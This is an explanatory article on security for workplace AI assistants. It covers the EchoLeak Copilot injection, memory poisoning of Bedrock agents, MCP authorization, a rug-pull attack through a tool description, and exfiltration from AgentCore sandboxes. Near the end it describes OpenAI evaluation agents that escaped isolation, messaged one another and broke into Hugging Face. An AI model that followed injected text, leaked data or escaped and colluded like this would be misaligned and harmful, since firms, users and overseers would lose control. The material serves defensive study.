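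Two trust boundaries failed. The model's input mixed a stranger's text with internal documents, and Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed the ones in that text. A filter meant to strip external links from the model's answers then let one through, and a browser rule restricting where the answer could load content from did not stop the data from leaving.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on June 11. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously. But the attack could keep the email out of Copilot's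 answer, so a victim would have had little to notice or report.

A permission filter checks whether an employee may read a document. Here the employee could read both the email and the files. The exploit depended on who wrote the email and where the answer could send data, and an access control list for readers covers neither. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the discoverers also argue that an email with no privileges should not be able to relate to privileged data, especially through a language model.

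Microsoft now offers a control closer to that principle. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a policy that keeps mail from outside the organization out of Copilot's context. The policy has been in public preview since August and is off by default, with general release due in February 2027. According to Microsoft's roadmap, it will also cover custom agents that firms publish inside Copilot. The policy checks only the sender's domain, so an attacker cannot get past it by wording a message cleverly, but mail from a colleague's hijacked account would still pass. It would also stop the invoice assistant from reading invoices that arrive by email, which is a large part of its job.

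### The confidential emails

Employees may be allowed to read some documents that the assistant should not use. Firms mark these documents with sensitivity labels, and a data loss prevention policy can make Copilot skip items with a given label. Microsoft says that under the 2025 version of the rule, a labeled item could still appear in an answer's citations, but Copilot was not supposed to use its content.

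TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that a bug in Copilot Chat was discovered on January 21, 2026, and quotes Microsoft's notice that Copilot was "incorrectly" processing emails with a confidential label. The bug affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes, though TechRadar reasons that sent threads would also contain incoming messages.

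Microsoft told Windows Report (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*) that Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails that a user had written and that were in the user's own Drafts and Sent Items folders. It said this "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" and that it had sent a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide. Microsoft's statement did not include the number of customers affected.

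Microsoft also said that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". That is plausible for the access controls, because users got back their own mail. But it is a strange description of the policies, which were meant to keep this content away from Copilot. Customers could set the label and the policy, but they relied on Microsoft's software to apply them. Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Microsoft's competitor AWS, told The Stack that many executives treat their duty as done once they apply a label, even though the protection depends on the provider's latest code.

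Even when a label works, it has another weakness, because it belongs to a file and an assistant's answer is new text. Suppose the employee asks for a summary of a confidential contract and pastes the summary into a team page. More people can read the page than the contract, and the page has no label unless a person or a program adds one. The next time the indexer runs, it copies the summary with the page's permissions. Information-flow control would carry the label along with the content.

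### False documents and lasting memories

Access control lists for readers do nothing about what people write. Anyone who can add a file to a folder that the index covers can put text before every colleague who may read that folder. For a planted document to do harm, retrieval must select it and the model must then act on it:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

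The injection tests in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* gave the model the hostile document as its task, so they measure only how likely the model is to follow the injected instructions once it has read the document. In a large index, the chance of retrieving that document for an arbitrary question may be small, but EchoLeak's discoverers described how a sender could make retrieval of an email more likely.

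A planted document can mislead a model without containing any instructions. For example, a forged notice might say that a supplier has changed banks. Training the model to resist injected commands doesn't help much here, because the notice contains none, and a model that reports its sources accurately will repeat the false claim. The firm can limit who may write to the indexed folders, and it can check the account number against a record that the forger could not alter.

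When an agent has memory, a malicious document can affect sessions after the one in which the agent read it. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published by Unit 42 in October 2025, demonstrated this on Amazon's Bedrock Agents. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant that could read web pages and had memory turned on. At the end of each session, a model summarizes the conversation, and the platform adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. A user gave the assistant a link to a malicious page. Nothing odd happened in that conversation, but text from the page ended up in the summary, and in a later session the assistant sent the user's conversation history to an outside server.

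An instruction hierarchy ranks web pages lowest, but once a model had summarized this page into a memory, the platform put the summary among the agent's own instructions, with nothing to show that it came from an outside source. Deleting the page afterwards would not have deleted the memory, which a developer can set Bedrock to keep for up to 365 days.

Unit 42 showed that the attack can work but did not measure how often. It used the default prompts and left off Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filters. Amazon replied that turning on the filters' prompt-attack policy provides effective protection, but Unit 42 did not test this claim. The platform stores summaries under a memory ID, and Unit 42 gave each user a separate one, so the attack affected only one user. Christodorescu and colleagues include a similar attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory among their 11 case studies.

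Assistants are also building memories from more sources. Since October 2026, Copilot's personalization feature has learned from Teams chats, meeting transcripts and emails, according to Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026). Much of that material comes from other people, including some outside the firm. Administrators and users can turn the feature on or off, but they cannot exclude individual sources such as email.

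## Whose authority does a tool call carry?

Document permissions limit what the assistant can read. To create a payment draft, the assistant must also write to the finance system. That system receives only an operation name, some arguments and a credential, not the employee's request or the invoice, and it must accept or reject the call based on the credential.

The credential is often an access token from OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to their account at another service without sharing a password. The employee logs in at an authorization server and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The server then gives the application a token to attach to each request. Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

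### Three ways to give an agent access

In the simplest arrangement, the assistant uses the employee's token. The finance system can check that the token is valid and that the employee may create drafts, and it will refuse anything the employee couldn't do by hand. But it can't check whether the employee wanted this draft, because a call prompted by text in the invoice arrives with the same token as one the employee asked for. The assistant can therefore become a confused deputy with all the authority the token covers. If that includes editing supplier records, a forged invoice may cause the assistant to change those too.

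*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance that the US National Security Agency published in May, includes a case of this kind. Users who connected an MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting service, gave its tools blanket permission to act for them, so the tools could read and write in all their repositories, private and public. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy private content into public repositories without the user's knowledge. A check on the user's rights would not have caught this, because the user was allowed to read the private repositories and write to the public ones. The access token did not enforce the boundary between private and public repositories. A token limited to a single repository would have contained the damage.

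A firm can instead give the assistant a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and use it for everyone. The finance system then checks only what the account may do, and the account needs enough rights to serve every employee who uses the assistant. An intern who can't open the ledger can ask the assistant about it, and the finance system can't tell the intern from the chief accountant, so the assistant's own software has to. The assistant could therefore become a confused deputy for employees with fewer rights as well as for the supplier. The finance system's log also records all of the assistant's actions under the same name, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's invented procurement case.

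In the third arrangement, the assistant has its own identity and the employee delegates rights to it. Its token identifies both. The finance system can check the employee's rights and the assistant's separately, so it could let the employee release payments but refuse the same request when it comes through the assistant. Its log can also distinguish drafts the employee typed from drafts the assistant created.

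The difference can be written with sets. Let $U$ be the actions open to the employee, $S$ those open to the shared account, and $A$ those the firm allows the assistant. The actions that a call can carry out are then

$$\text{employee's token: } U, \qquad \text{shared account: } S, \qquad \text{delegation: } U \cap A.$$

If the task needs only the actions in $T$, hostile text can misuse any other action in the set that applies. Delegation usually reduces this excess, but removing it requires knowing $T$ in advance, and nobody fully knows $T$ for an agent. Hostile text can also corrupt an action inside $T$. For example, the assistant is meant to create drafts, and a draft with the forger's account number passes every identity check.

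### How MCP's authorization rules developed

The first version of MCP, in November 2024, had no authorization framework and left the matter to developers. MCP has since tightened its authentication rules four times, according to the headline of Dhamsania (2026). The March 2025 version introduced a framework based on OAuth 2.1. Until June 2025, according to Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, MCP servers were responsible for logging users in and issuing tokens. The maintainers then moved both jobs to a separate authorization server, so a firm can use the login system it already has, and the MCP server only checks the tokens it receives.

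The June version also made clients name the server for which they want a token. A server must reject tokens meant for any other server. Otherwise a malicious server could take the token an employee's assistant sent it and use it to access the ledger. For the same reason, an MCP server may not forward a client's token to another service. If the ledger server needs data from a bank, it must get a separate token from the bank. Model Context Protocol's security guidance adds that a forwarded token may cause the bank to log the request as coming from the wrong party.

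In November 2025, MCP added a way to grant permissions in steps. The assistant can start with permission to read the ledger. When it first tries to create a draft, the server refuses and returns the name of the missing scope, and the client asks the employee to approve it. This applies least privilege to tasks whose required permissions become clear along the way, but it works only if the server's developer has defined narrow scopes.

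Authorization is still optional in the July 28, 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to the protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Servers that run on the user's machine and exchange messages through the operating system take their credentials from the local environment instead. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in late April. Some of those presumably require a token, so 12,520 is an upper bound on the number that anyone could use without one.

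### What changed in July 2026

An assistant may connect to many MCP servers, each with its own authorization server, and an attacker might control one of those authorization servers. In a mix-up attack, that server gets the client to send it a login code or token that a legitimate one issued. The July version counters this with issuer validation. Before sending the employee to log in, the client records which authorization server (the issuer) it chose. If the response includes an issuer name, the client must compare it exactly with the recorded issuer and discard the response if they differ.

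The rule has a gap, because the specification says only that authorization servers "should" include their name. If the name is missing from a response, the client must reject the response if the server has announced that it includes the name, but continues if the server has announced nothing. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later version.

Clients also hold their own credentials, which identify the application rather than the employee. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) now requires clients to store these credentials under the name of the issuer that granted them and never use them with any other issuer. If the ledger server moves to a new authorization server, a client that holds such credentials has to register again.

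The July version also deprecates dynamic client registration in favor of client metadata documents. Dynamic registration let a program register itself with an authorization server and receive an ID without anyone's involvement. With metadata documents, the client's ID is a web address that the application's developer controls, according to Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026). A document at that address gives the application's name and the destinations to which an authorization server may send login codes. The server fetches the document, checks that the ID inside matches the address, and refuses any destination not listed there.

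An impostor can copy the application's name but can't publish at its address. Programs on the employee's machine are an exception, because they receive authorization codes at a local address that another program there could claim. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires the authorization server to show the employee where the code will be sent.

Dynamic registration had helped create a different kind of confused deputy. Some MCP servers act as proxies for another company's service and use a single client ID there for every client that connects to them. If that service has recorded an employee's earlier consent to the ID, it may skip the consent screen when a newly registered, malicious client makes a request, giving that client access the employee never approved. MCP requires such servers to get consent separately for each client.

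Tabata (2026) writes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the refinements introduce no fundamentally new authorization concepts and apply practices that OAuth deployments have used for years. That makes them easier to trust, but it also means they protect against the problems OAuth was built for, in which the wrong party obtains a token. Prompt injection can work even when every token is valid and the OAuth checks detect nothing. *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer*, by the identity-security vendor SlashID, concentrates on attacks of this kind.

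### Approval by the employer

Under the standard rules of the Model Context Protocol, each employee authorizes each server separately. Security teams have no central policy, and an employee can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Enterprise-managed authorization, an optional extension to the protocol that has been declared stable, moves the decision to the firm's identity provider, the service through which staff log in.

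An administrator approves the ledger server once for the finance department. When the employee signs in to the assistant, the client obtains a signed assertion from the identity provider and exchanges it at the ledger's authorization server for an access token, without showing the employee a consent screen. The company that receives the assertion keeps some control. Atlassian, for example, which offers the feature in private beta, checks the employer's assertion and then issues its own token with its own scopes. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Claude and Visual Studio Code support it as clients, and Asana, Figma, Linear and others support it on their servers.

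The firm can grant and withdraw access in one place and keep a single record of those decisions. But employees may end up with many more servers connected than they would have chosen, because every server the administrator approved for them connects at first login. Dhamsania cites a Unit 42 test in which attacks succeeded 78.3 percent of the time against an agent with five connected MCP servers. The article gives no rate for an agent with one server, so the figure can't show how much each connection adds to the risk. More connections plausibly do increase it, because every server puts text into the same context.

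### The dispute over handles

The July version drew more criticism for replacing sessions with handles. Kale objects that a handle, such as a draft number, is merely a string in the conversation, so an attacker could plant or obtain one through hostile text in a support ticket or a tool's response. A server that accepts a handle without checking who presents it may then act on another user's draft. In Kale's account, the new design shifts enforcement from the protocol to individual developers, who must check on every request what some systems checked when a session began.

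In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal behind the change, Alexander (2026) argues that sessions never had a consistent meaning. ChatGPT opened a new session for each tool call, most desktop applications kept one from launch to exit, and web clients typically opened one per page load. A server that stored a draft in the session might therefore lose it before the next call or share it among unrelated conversations. Sessions also set a single boundary for all state, so several agents shopping together could not share a basket while using separate browsers. Explicit handles allow this. The change broke less than it might have, since 90 percent of a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, as classified by a language model, made no reference to session IDs in their application code.

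Alexander compares a handle to the address of a Google document. The address turns up in browser histories and chats, which does little harm because Google checks each reader against the document's permissions. A server with logins should likewise check on every call that the user is allowed to use the handle. Session IDs had also required this check, but servers did not always perform it. MCP's own Python SDK matched requests to sessions by ID alone, so any other logged-in user who learned the ID could take over the session.

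This is a good answer to the charge that the weakness is new, but it is weaker on exposure. Alexander grants that handles will appear in places where session IDs did not, such as chat logs and the prompts of other agents. Removing sessions also led the maintainers to drop a command that listed running tasks because, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), they couldn't limit its results safely without sessions. MCP's security guidance now forbids servers that implement authorization from treating possession of a handle as authentication, and recommends storing each handle under the verified user's ID.

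A server without logins can check only the handle. Alexander advises such servers to generate handles with at least 128 random bits and to let them expire. This protects against guessing, but not against hostile text that gets the model to reveal a handle it already has. Checking the user also has a limit, because if the invoice's text leads the assistant to alter a different draft belonging to the same employee, the token and the handle are both valid.

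### The NSA's eight concerns

The NSA's May guidance covers the previous version of MCP. The agency's main criticism is that MCP's spread "has outpaced the development of its security model", and it compares the protocol to the early web, which was also flexible but underspecified. The table lists the NSA's eight concerns alongside the July version's changes.

| NSA's concern | What can go wrong | What the July version changes |
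|---|---|---|
| Access control | Many implementations omit authentication; others don't separate the right to read from the right to change or delete | Servers can no longer rely on a session to carry permissions, but authorization stays optional |
| Insecure serialization (how software packs data into messages) | A recipient treats text inside a message as code or instructions | Developers can write stricter formats for arguments; data and instructions still mix |
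| Poor approval workflows | An approved server gains new abilities or data without asking again | Servers may question users only while handling a request; no new duty to renew approval |
| Token and session security | A thief reuses a token or session ID and poses as the client | No sessions to hijack, and clients check issuers; short token lifetimes remain a recommendation |
| Misconfiguration and poor implementation | A developer reuses a simple server for sensitive data without isolating tasks | Little, since isolation remains the operator's job |
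| Inconsistent behavior | Systems interpret the same context differently, and an attacker exploits the gap | One source of variation, the session, is gone; models still vary |
| Poor or missing audit logs | Investigators can't reconstruct an incident | Standard field names help link a call across systems; developers still choose what to log |
| Denial of service and fatigue | Floods of requests or needlessly complex tasks exhaust a server | Gateways can limit traffic by tool name, and developers get guidance on limiting complex formats |

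The July version makes its largest improvements to the handling of tokens and sessions. It also reduces a risk that the NSA stresses in its summary, which is that MCP lets servers make requests of clients, the reverse of the usual pattern. A server can now make such requests only while it is processing a client's request, and the maintainers have deprecated the feature that lets servers use the client's model. Deprecated features keep working for at least a year.

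The new version may make duplicated operations more likely. The NSA notes that MCP does not guarantee idempotency, the property that repeating an operation has no further effect. Under the July rules, a client that loses its connection during a call must resend the call as a new request with a new ID. If the finance system had already created the draft, the second request may create another, unless the system's developer built in a way to recognize duplicates.

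The protocol's history supports the NSA's claim that adoption has outpaced security, although the guidance itself relies on a reading of the specification and on individual cases, and doesn't measure how many deployments are unsafe. MCP launched without authorization rules, and every revision since has had to add or tighten them. New rules also protect only those who adopt them, and Dhamsania warns that servers from the first year probably still rely on assumptions that the specification has dropped. A more basic limit, stated in the protocol's documentation and quoted by the NSA, is that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level.

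### What the NSA recommends

The guidance makes nine recommendations. Before connecting anything, a firm should choose maintained projects, since the maintainers of many popular servers have archived them. It should audit the code and run the servers itself where it can. After that, it should keep an inventory of its MCP software, follow vulnerability reports and patch promptly. It should scan its own network for MCP servers that nobody approved or that require no login.

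The NSA wants system designers to set explicit trust boundaries among agents, plugins, models and users, and to keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data. An outgoing proxy should restrict which outside addresses the system can reach. Tools should run in sandboxes with only the access they need. Servers should check every argument against a strict format and a sensible range, and refuse to pass on arguments whose origin is unclear.

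The NSA also suggests that developers sign messages and add expiry times, so that a recipient can detect tampering and reject old copies. It recommends that operators treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step and filter it. They should also log every call with its parameters and the identities involved, and feed those logs into their existing monitoring.

Some of these measures would help more than others against a forged invoice. A signature shows that a message came from the mail server unaltered, but the mail server would deliver the forgery too. Output filters that look for forbidden keywords are open to David C's objection that an attacker can always rephrase. The outgoing proxy and the separation of tools are more useful because they limit what a misled assistant can do regardless of the wording, although neither would stop a draft with the wrong account number.

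### When an approval no longer fits

The third concern in the table affects even careful users. People approve a tool based on its description and behavior at the time, but the provider of a remote server can later change both. According to the NSA, an approved server can often gain new capabilities or reach new data without another prompt, and users often never learn of the change. A service that was harmless when approved could start reading sensitive records without review.

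In a case described by the NSA, researchers connected an MCP client to a trusted server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it after the second use. The new description influenced the client, which then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages without notifying the user or getting approval.

Two boundaries failed in that demonstration. The user had approved a description that was no longer in use, and text from one server affected how the client used another because the model's context contained text from both. The rules on tokens would not have helped, because the malicious server didn't need a WhatsApp token when it could act through a confused deputy that already held one.

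One defense is to pin the tool's definition. When an administrator approves a tool, a registry stores a fingerprint of its name, description and argument format. The registry recomputes the fingerprint whenever the server lists its tools, and blocks the tool if the fingerprint has changed. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft's guidance for its Azure cloud recommends such a registry. Pinning would have detected the change in the WhatsApp case.

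A fingerprint covers only what the server publishes about itself. If the operator of a remote server changes the code but not the description, the fingerprint still matches. The change can then be detected only from what the tool does, for example if a weather tool begins to ask for customer names. Servers may also offer different tools to users with different permissions, so an employee's list may differ from the one an administrator reviewed. These gaps matter more under enterprise-managed authorization, where one outdated approval can cover a whole department.

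Asking for approval again after every change adds consent prompts. MCP's maintainers say repeated prompts are among the biggest complaints from companies, and people who see prompts all day tend to click through them. A sensible compromise would be to renew approval only when a tool gains access to new data or becomes able to change something, and to just record a reworded description. A firm that does this still needs a person or program to read the changes, because the WhatsApp attack consisted of a reworded description.

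### An AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI has blamed North Korea. Binance said on November 3 that the intrusion had lasted months. A tampered developer download, a fake recruitment process and internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials connected with the affected engineers, Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*.

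In the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cyber expert says that Binance's own AI tools became part of the hack and that it exposed failures in the security of workplace AI. The other steps need not have involved AI, since fake interviews and poisoned downloads are old methods, but the attackers may have used it anyway. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people.

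The case suggests that an internal assistant with access to many colleagues' machines or files is valuable to an intruder who already has a foothold, even if the model makes no mistakes. How much a narrower credential would have helped depends on whose authority the tool carried. An intruder with an employee's account would have gained little from a tool limited to that employee's rights, but could have used a tool with its own broad account to reach people the employee could not.

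### Separate identities for agents

Delegation with two names in the token gives the receiving service the most to check, and much of what it needs already exists, including an OAuth standard for token exchange, RFC 8693. The assistant presents the employee's token together with proof of its own identity, and the authorization server returns a new token with narrower scopes and a field that names the assistant as the actor. If the assistant hands part of the job to another agent, the next token can name that agent as the current actor and nest the assistant inside its entry, so the ledger receives the whole chain. API Evangelist's *Week of August 1* (2026) pointed to new worked examples of this exchange for agents, after a year in which most answers to how an agent authenticates had been "a shrug and a diagram".

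Cloud platforms can give a running program, or workload, an identity and short-lived credentials, so that nobody has to paste a permanent key into a file. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, does the same across different platforms. Such an identity establishes which program is calling but not on whose behalf. An assistant that serves 500 employees may have a single workload identity for all of them, so a firm also needs token exchange to keep the employee's name attached to the call.

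MCP does not yet have a standard way to combine these pieces. Its authorization rules are designed for a person who can give consent in a browser, according to Model Context Protocol's roadmap. Increasingly, the caller is a cloud workload acting for a user who isn't present, or an agent that starts other agents and should give them less authority than it has. Existing servers work around this with pasted keys and long-lived tokens. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, published on August 22, Soria Parra (2026) announced that agent identity had become a separate priority, and a working group was then forming. The plans include DPoP, an OAuth extension that ties a token to a secret key held by the client, so that a stolen token is useless without the key.

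The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also at an early stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity center published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software agents and invited comments on a possible demonstration project. For now, firms that deploy agents have to build delegation themselves from OAuth and cloud features, and it works only with services that can interpret the second name in the token.

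## What does a sandbox for model-run code keep in, and what does it let out?

Tokens and scopes limit which services the assistant may call, but they do little to limit what happens when it writes and runs a program to compare the invoice with the ledger. A reviewer can list everything an assistant with three fixed tools could do. This is harder when the assistant can run programs, because a program can read every file in its execution environment, start other programs, open network connections and use whatever credentials it finds.

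No one can review the program when the firm deploys the assistant either, because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an agent in effect writes many programs as it runs.

Outsiders can also influence what those programs do. Getting hostile code to run on someone else's machine is usually the hard part of an attack, but a code interpreter is designed to run code, so the sandbox has to contain any hostile code that runs there. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), from the research group of the security company BeyondTrust, describes several ways an attacker could get such code to run, including injecting instructions through a web page or file and compromising one of the more than 270 third-party packages that came with the AWS interpreter.

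### What the code shares with its host

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls every program's access to memory, files, devices and the network. Programs get this access through system calls, of which Linux has more than 300. The main kinds of isolation differ in how much of the host's kernel the untrusted code can reach.

The lightest kind of sandbox restricts a single process. The kernel blocks certain system calls or access to certain folders, and otherwise treats the process like any other program. This barely slows the code, but the code still runs directly on the host's kernel and can use any host resource the rules don't block.

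A container gives the code its own view of the machine, with separate files, processes and network settings, and caps its use of memory and processor time. Developers like containers because they start quickly and include the libraries a program needs. But containers on the same machine normally share the host's kernel, so one serious kernel bug can let code escape its container and get into others.

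A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, sits between the sandboxed code and the host's kernel. gVisor is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host kernel. To reach the host, code has to defeat gVisor and then find a flaw in the few calls gVisor may make. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor, and some programs don't run at all because it doesn't reproduce every feature of Linux.

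A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. It shares the host's processor, memory and hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. A hypervisor offers far fewer operations than a kernel, which leaves fewer places for bugs. The separation is still incomplete, because processor flaws have occasionally leaked data between virtual machines. AWS's microVM software, Firecracker, runs the code interpreter that BeyondTrust tested. BeyondTrust praised AWS for using it and said that other vendors of agent services isolate code less strongly.

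### Four questions behind one word

Vendors use "sandbox" for any of these, and sometimes for an unrelated network setting. A customer needs to know separately whether the code can reach the host, the network, credentials, and other users' data.

The kind of isolation mostly determines how well the host is protected. The other three depend on openings that the operator makes on purpose: a network route for fetching things, a credential for reading the firm's storage, and a shared folder for handing over results. A microVM with all three openings is very hard to break out of, but hostile code inside it may be able to do harm through them without breaking out.

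The risk also depends on the combination of what is in the sandbox and what can leave it. A secret inside is of little use to an outsider if nothing can get out, and an open network adds little risk if the sandbox holds nothing worth taking.

### Name lookups from an isolated mode

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's managed agent platform, and its Code Interpreter runs code for agents. Customers choose one of three network modes. Public mode has full internet access. VPC mode connects the interpreter to a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer controls. Sandbox mode was supposed to provide "complete isolation with no external access," according to AWS's documentation.

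BeyondTrust found that code in Sandbox mode could still look up names in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns website names and other names into numeric addresses. The sandbox blocked connections to those addresses but let the lookups out. A lookup ends at a server that the name's owner controls, and that server sends back the answer, so lookups and their answers can carry messages in both directions. BeyondTrust used them to control an interpreter from outside and to copy test files out of storage that the interpreter was allowed to read.

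BeyondTrust reported the flaw on September 1, 2025, while AgentCore was still in preview, and AWS reproduced it within three days. AWS deployed a fix on November 1. On November 17 it told BeyondTrust that it had rolled the fix back "due to other factors" and was working on a more robust one. The same day, Unit 42 separately reported the same flaw. On December 23 AWS said that there would be no fix and that it would change the documentation instead. A week later it scored the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and sent the researcher a $100 gift card. BeyondTrust disclosed the flaw publicly on March 16, 2026, and on April 15 AWS closed the path after all.

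In the interim, AWS said its services were "operating as expected". Sandbox mode lets code use Amazon's S3 storage, which requires looking up S3's address. AWS's revised documentation, *Resource management*, therefore describes "limited external network access" instead of none. AWS recommended VPC mode to anyone who needed complete isolation.

That explains why the sandbox needed some lookups, but not why it allowed lookups of every name on the internet. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gebala, 2026) reports a practitioner's tests of all three modes on April 26, after the fix. Code in Sandbox mode could still connect to S3 while lookups of outside names failed, so S3 access evidently didn't depend on those lookups. AWS never said publicly what the "other factors" were, and closing the path may have been harder than it looks from outside. But for months customers had been choosing permissions based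 on the original promise. Unit 42 notes that people who trust the word "sandbox" often give an interpreter permissions they would never give one with internet access.

### Credentials inside the sandbox

A customer can attach a role, which is a set of permissions for using other AWS services, to a code interpreter. Software inside the microVM can collect temporary credentials for that role from an internal address called the metadata service. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* found that code in Sandbox mode could collect them too. A filter meant to prevent this searched submitted code for two fixed strings, and Sonrai got around it easily. David C objects to phrase-blocking for the same reason.

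The network setting in Sandbox mode let code reach S3 but few other AWS services. This limit applied only inside the sandbox, so anyone who took the role's credentials out could use them from any computer to reach every service the role covered. An employee with permission to run code in the interpreter could do the same without any prompt injection.

AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behavior and that customers are responsible for the roles they attach. It did publish a page on the subject, AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials", whatever the network mode. The page advises customers to give the role no more privileges than the people who can invoke it. This is a sound rule against confused deputies, though a hard one to follow when one interpreter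 serves both an intern and the chief accountant. (AWS's own starter role was far broader than an interpreter needs.)

Unit 42 found a related weakness in AgentCore Runtime, the component that runs an agent's own software. The Runtime's metadata service answered any simple request, so it could have exposed the agent's credentials to an outsider exploiting a common kind of web flaw, one that lets them make a server fetch an address they choose. The newer version of the service requires the caller to obtain a session token first, which an attacker usually can't do through such a flaw. Since February 14, 2026, newly deployed agents have used only the newer version, and AWS lets customers turn off the old one on existing agents.

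Accounts that had never used these features before that date also get the newer version for the code interpreter, which otherwise supports both versions by default. The newer version makes little difference for the interpreter, because code running inside it can request a session token as easily as the credentials. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* recommends the more reliable remedy of attaching no role when the code doesn't need AWS services, so that the interpreter has no role credentials to leak.

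### What the April fix left open

After AWS closed the lookups, Sonrai Security returned to S3, the one service that Sandbox mode is meant to reach. Its *Global S3* found that code inside the sandbox could read from and write to other organizations' S3 storage if the owner allowed it, even when the interpreter had no role. Sonrai again established a two-way channel to the outside. Sonrai doesn't call this a vulnerability, since the access is a documented feature. AWS can't tell which storage a customer's code needs, and restricting access now could break legitimate work.

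Gebala considers Sandbox mode acceptable for many uses with untrusted input and regards a narrow role as the defense against theft through S3. Sonrai's result weakens that advice. A narrow role limits which files the code can open, but the ledger extract the employee just uploaded is already in the sandbox, and the code can write it to an outsider's storage without any role.

VPC mode can close this path, because the customer can list the S3 storage that the interpreter may use. But it can still leave DNS lookups open. Gebala's private network had no connection to the internet, and every attempt to connect to an outside address failed. His code could still look up outside names, because the resolver that AWS supplies to a private network answers for any name by default. Gebala didn't send data out through these lookups. When he added a DNS firewall that allowed only Amazon's names, the same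 code could no longer look up any others.

So the customer has to configure the stricter mode before it is actually stricter. An automated AWS compliance rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails both Public and Sandbox modes because neither is private. The rule checks only the mode, so based on Gebala's evidence, it would pass a private network that allows outside lookups and fail Sandbox mode, which now blocks them.

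AWS's sample design *Network architecture* notes that a DNS firewall doesn't stop code from connecting directly to an IP address. If a private network has a route to the internet, the customer therefore also has to restrict connections.

### Agents that left their isolation

In these tests, researchers acted as an outsider who had got code into the sandbox. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped their sandbox without an outsider's help. The company was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off the safeguards included in customers' versions. OpenAI said the models ran in a "highly isolated environment" that could access the network only to install software packages, through a service OpenAI hosted.

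According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents turned that service into a message board and a route to the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A few days before the Hugging Face break-in, heavy use by the agents had caused the package service to fail, and OpenAI had removed exposed credentials and rebuilt it with tighter access controls. By July 8 agents had regained internet access through it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which drew on messages and transcripts that OpenAI shared with the evaluation organization METR, reports that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

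The table puts the four questions to these environments. The AgentCore entries apply to custom interpreters as researchers found them in 2026.

| Can code reach... | AgentCore, Sandbox mode | AgentCore, VPC mode | OpenAI's evaluation sandboxes, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the host? | It runs in a microVM; the published tests report no way through | Same microVM design | Agents gained administrator access to a cluster that supported the virtual machines |
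| the network? | S3 storage anywhere, if its owner allows it; until April 15, also lookups of any name | Whatever the customer's network allows, including outside lookups unless a firewall blocks them | Officially only the package service; in fact the internet |
| credentials? | Those of the attached role, if there is one | The same | Agents obtained administrator rights over the package service |
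| other users' data? | Each session has a new microVM, but a broad role can open shared storage | The same | Agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages and files |

Changing AgentCore's network mode alters only one row, but in OpenAI's case a single shared service undermined the protections in several. Wijk and colleagues understand that the package service was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate, so agents could notice one another's installations before any of them tried to communicate. Giving each sandbox its own copy of the service would have stopped agents from noticing one another this way, but would have taken considerable resources with tens of thousands of agents running. OpenAI says it is now creating more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access.

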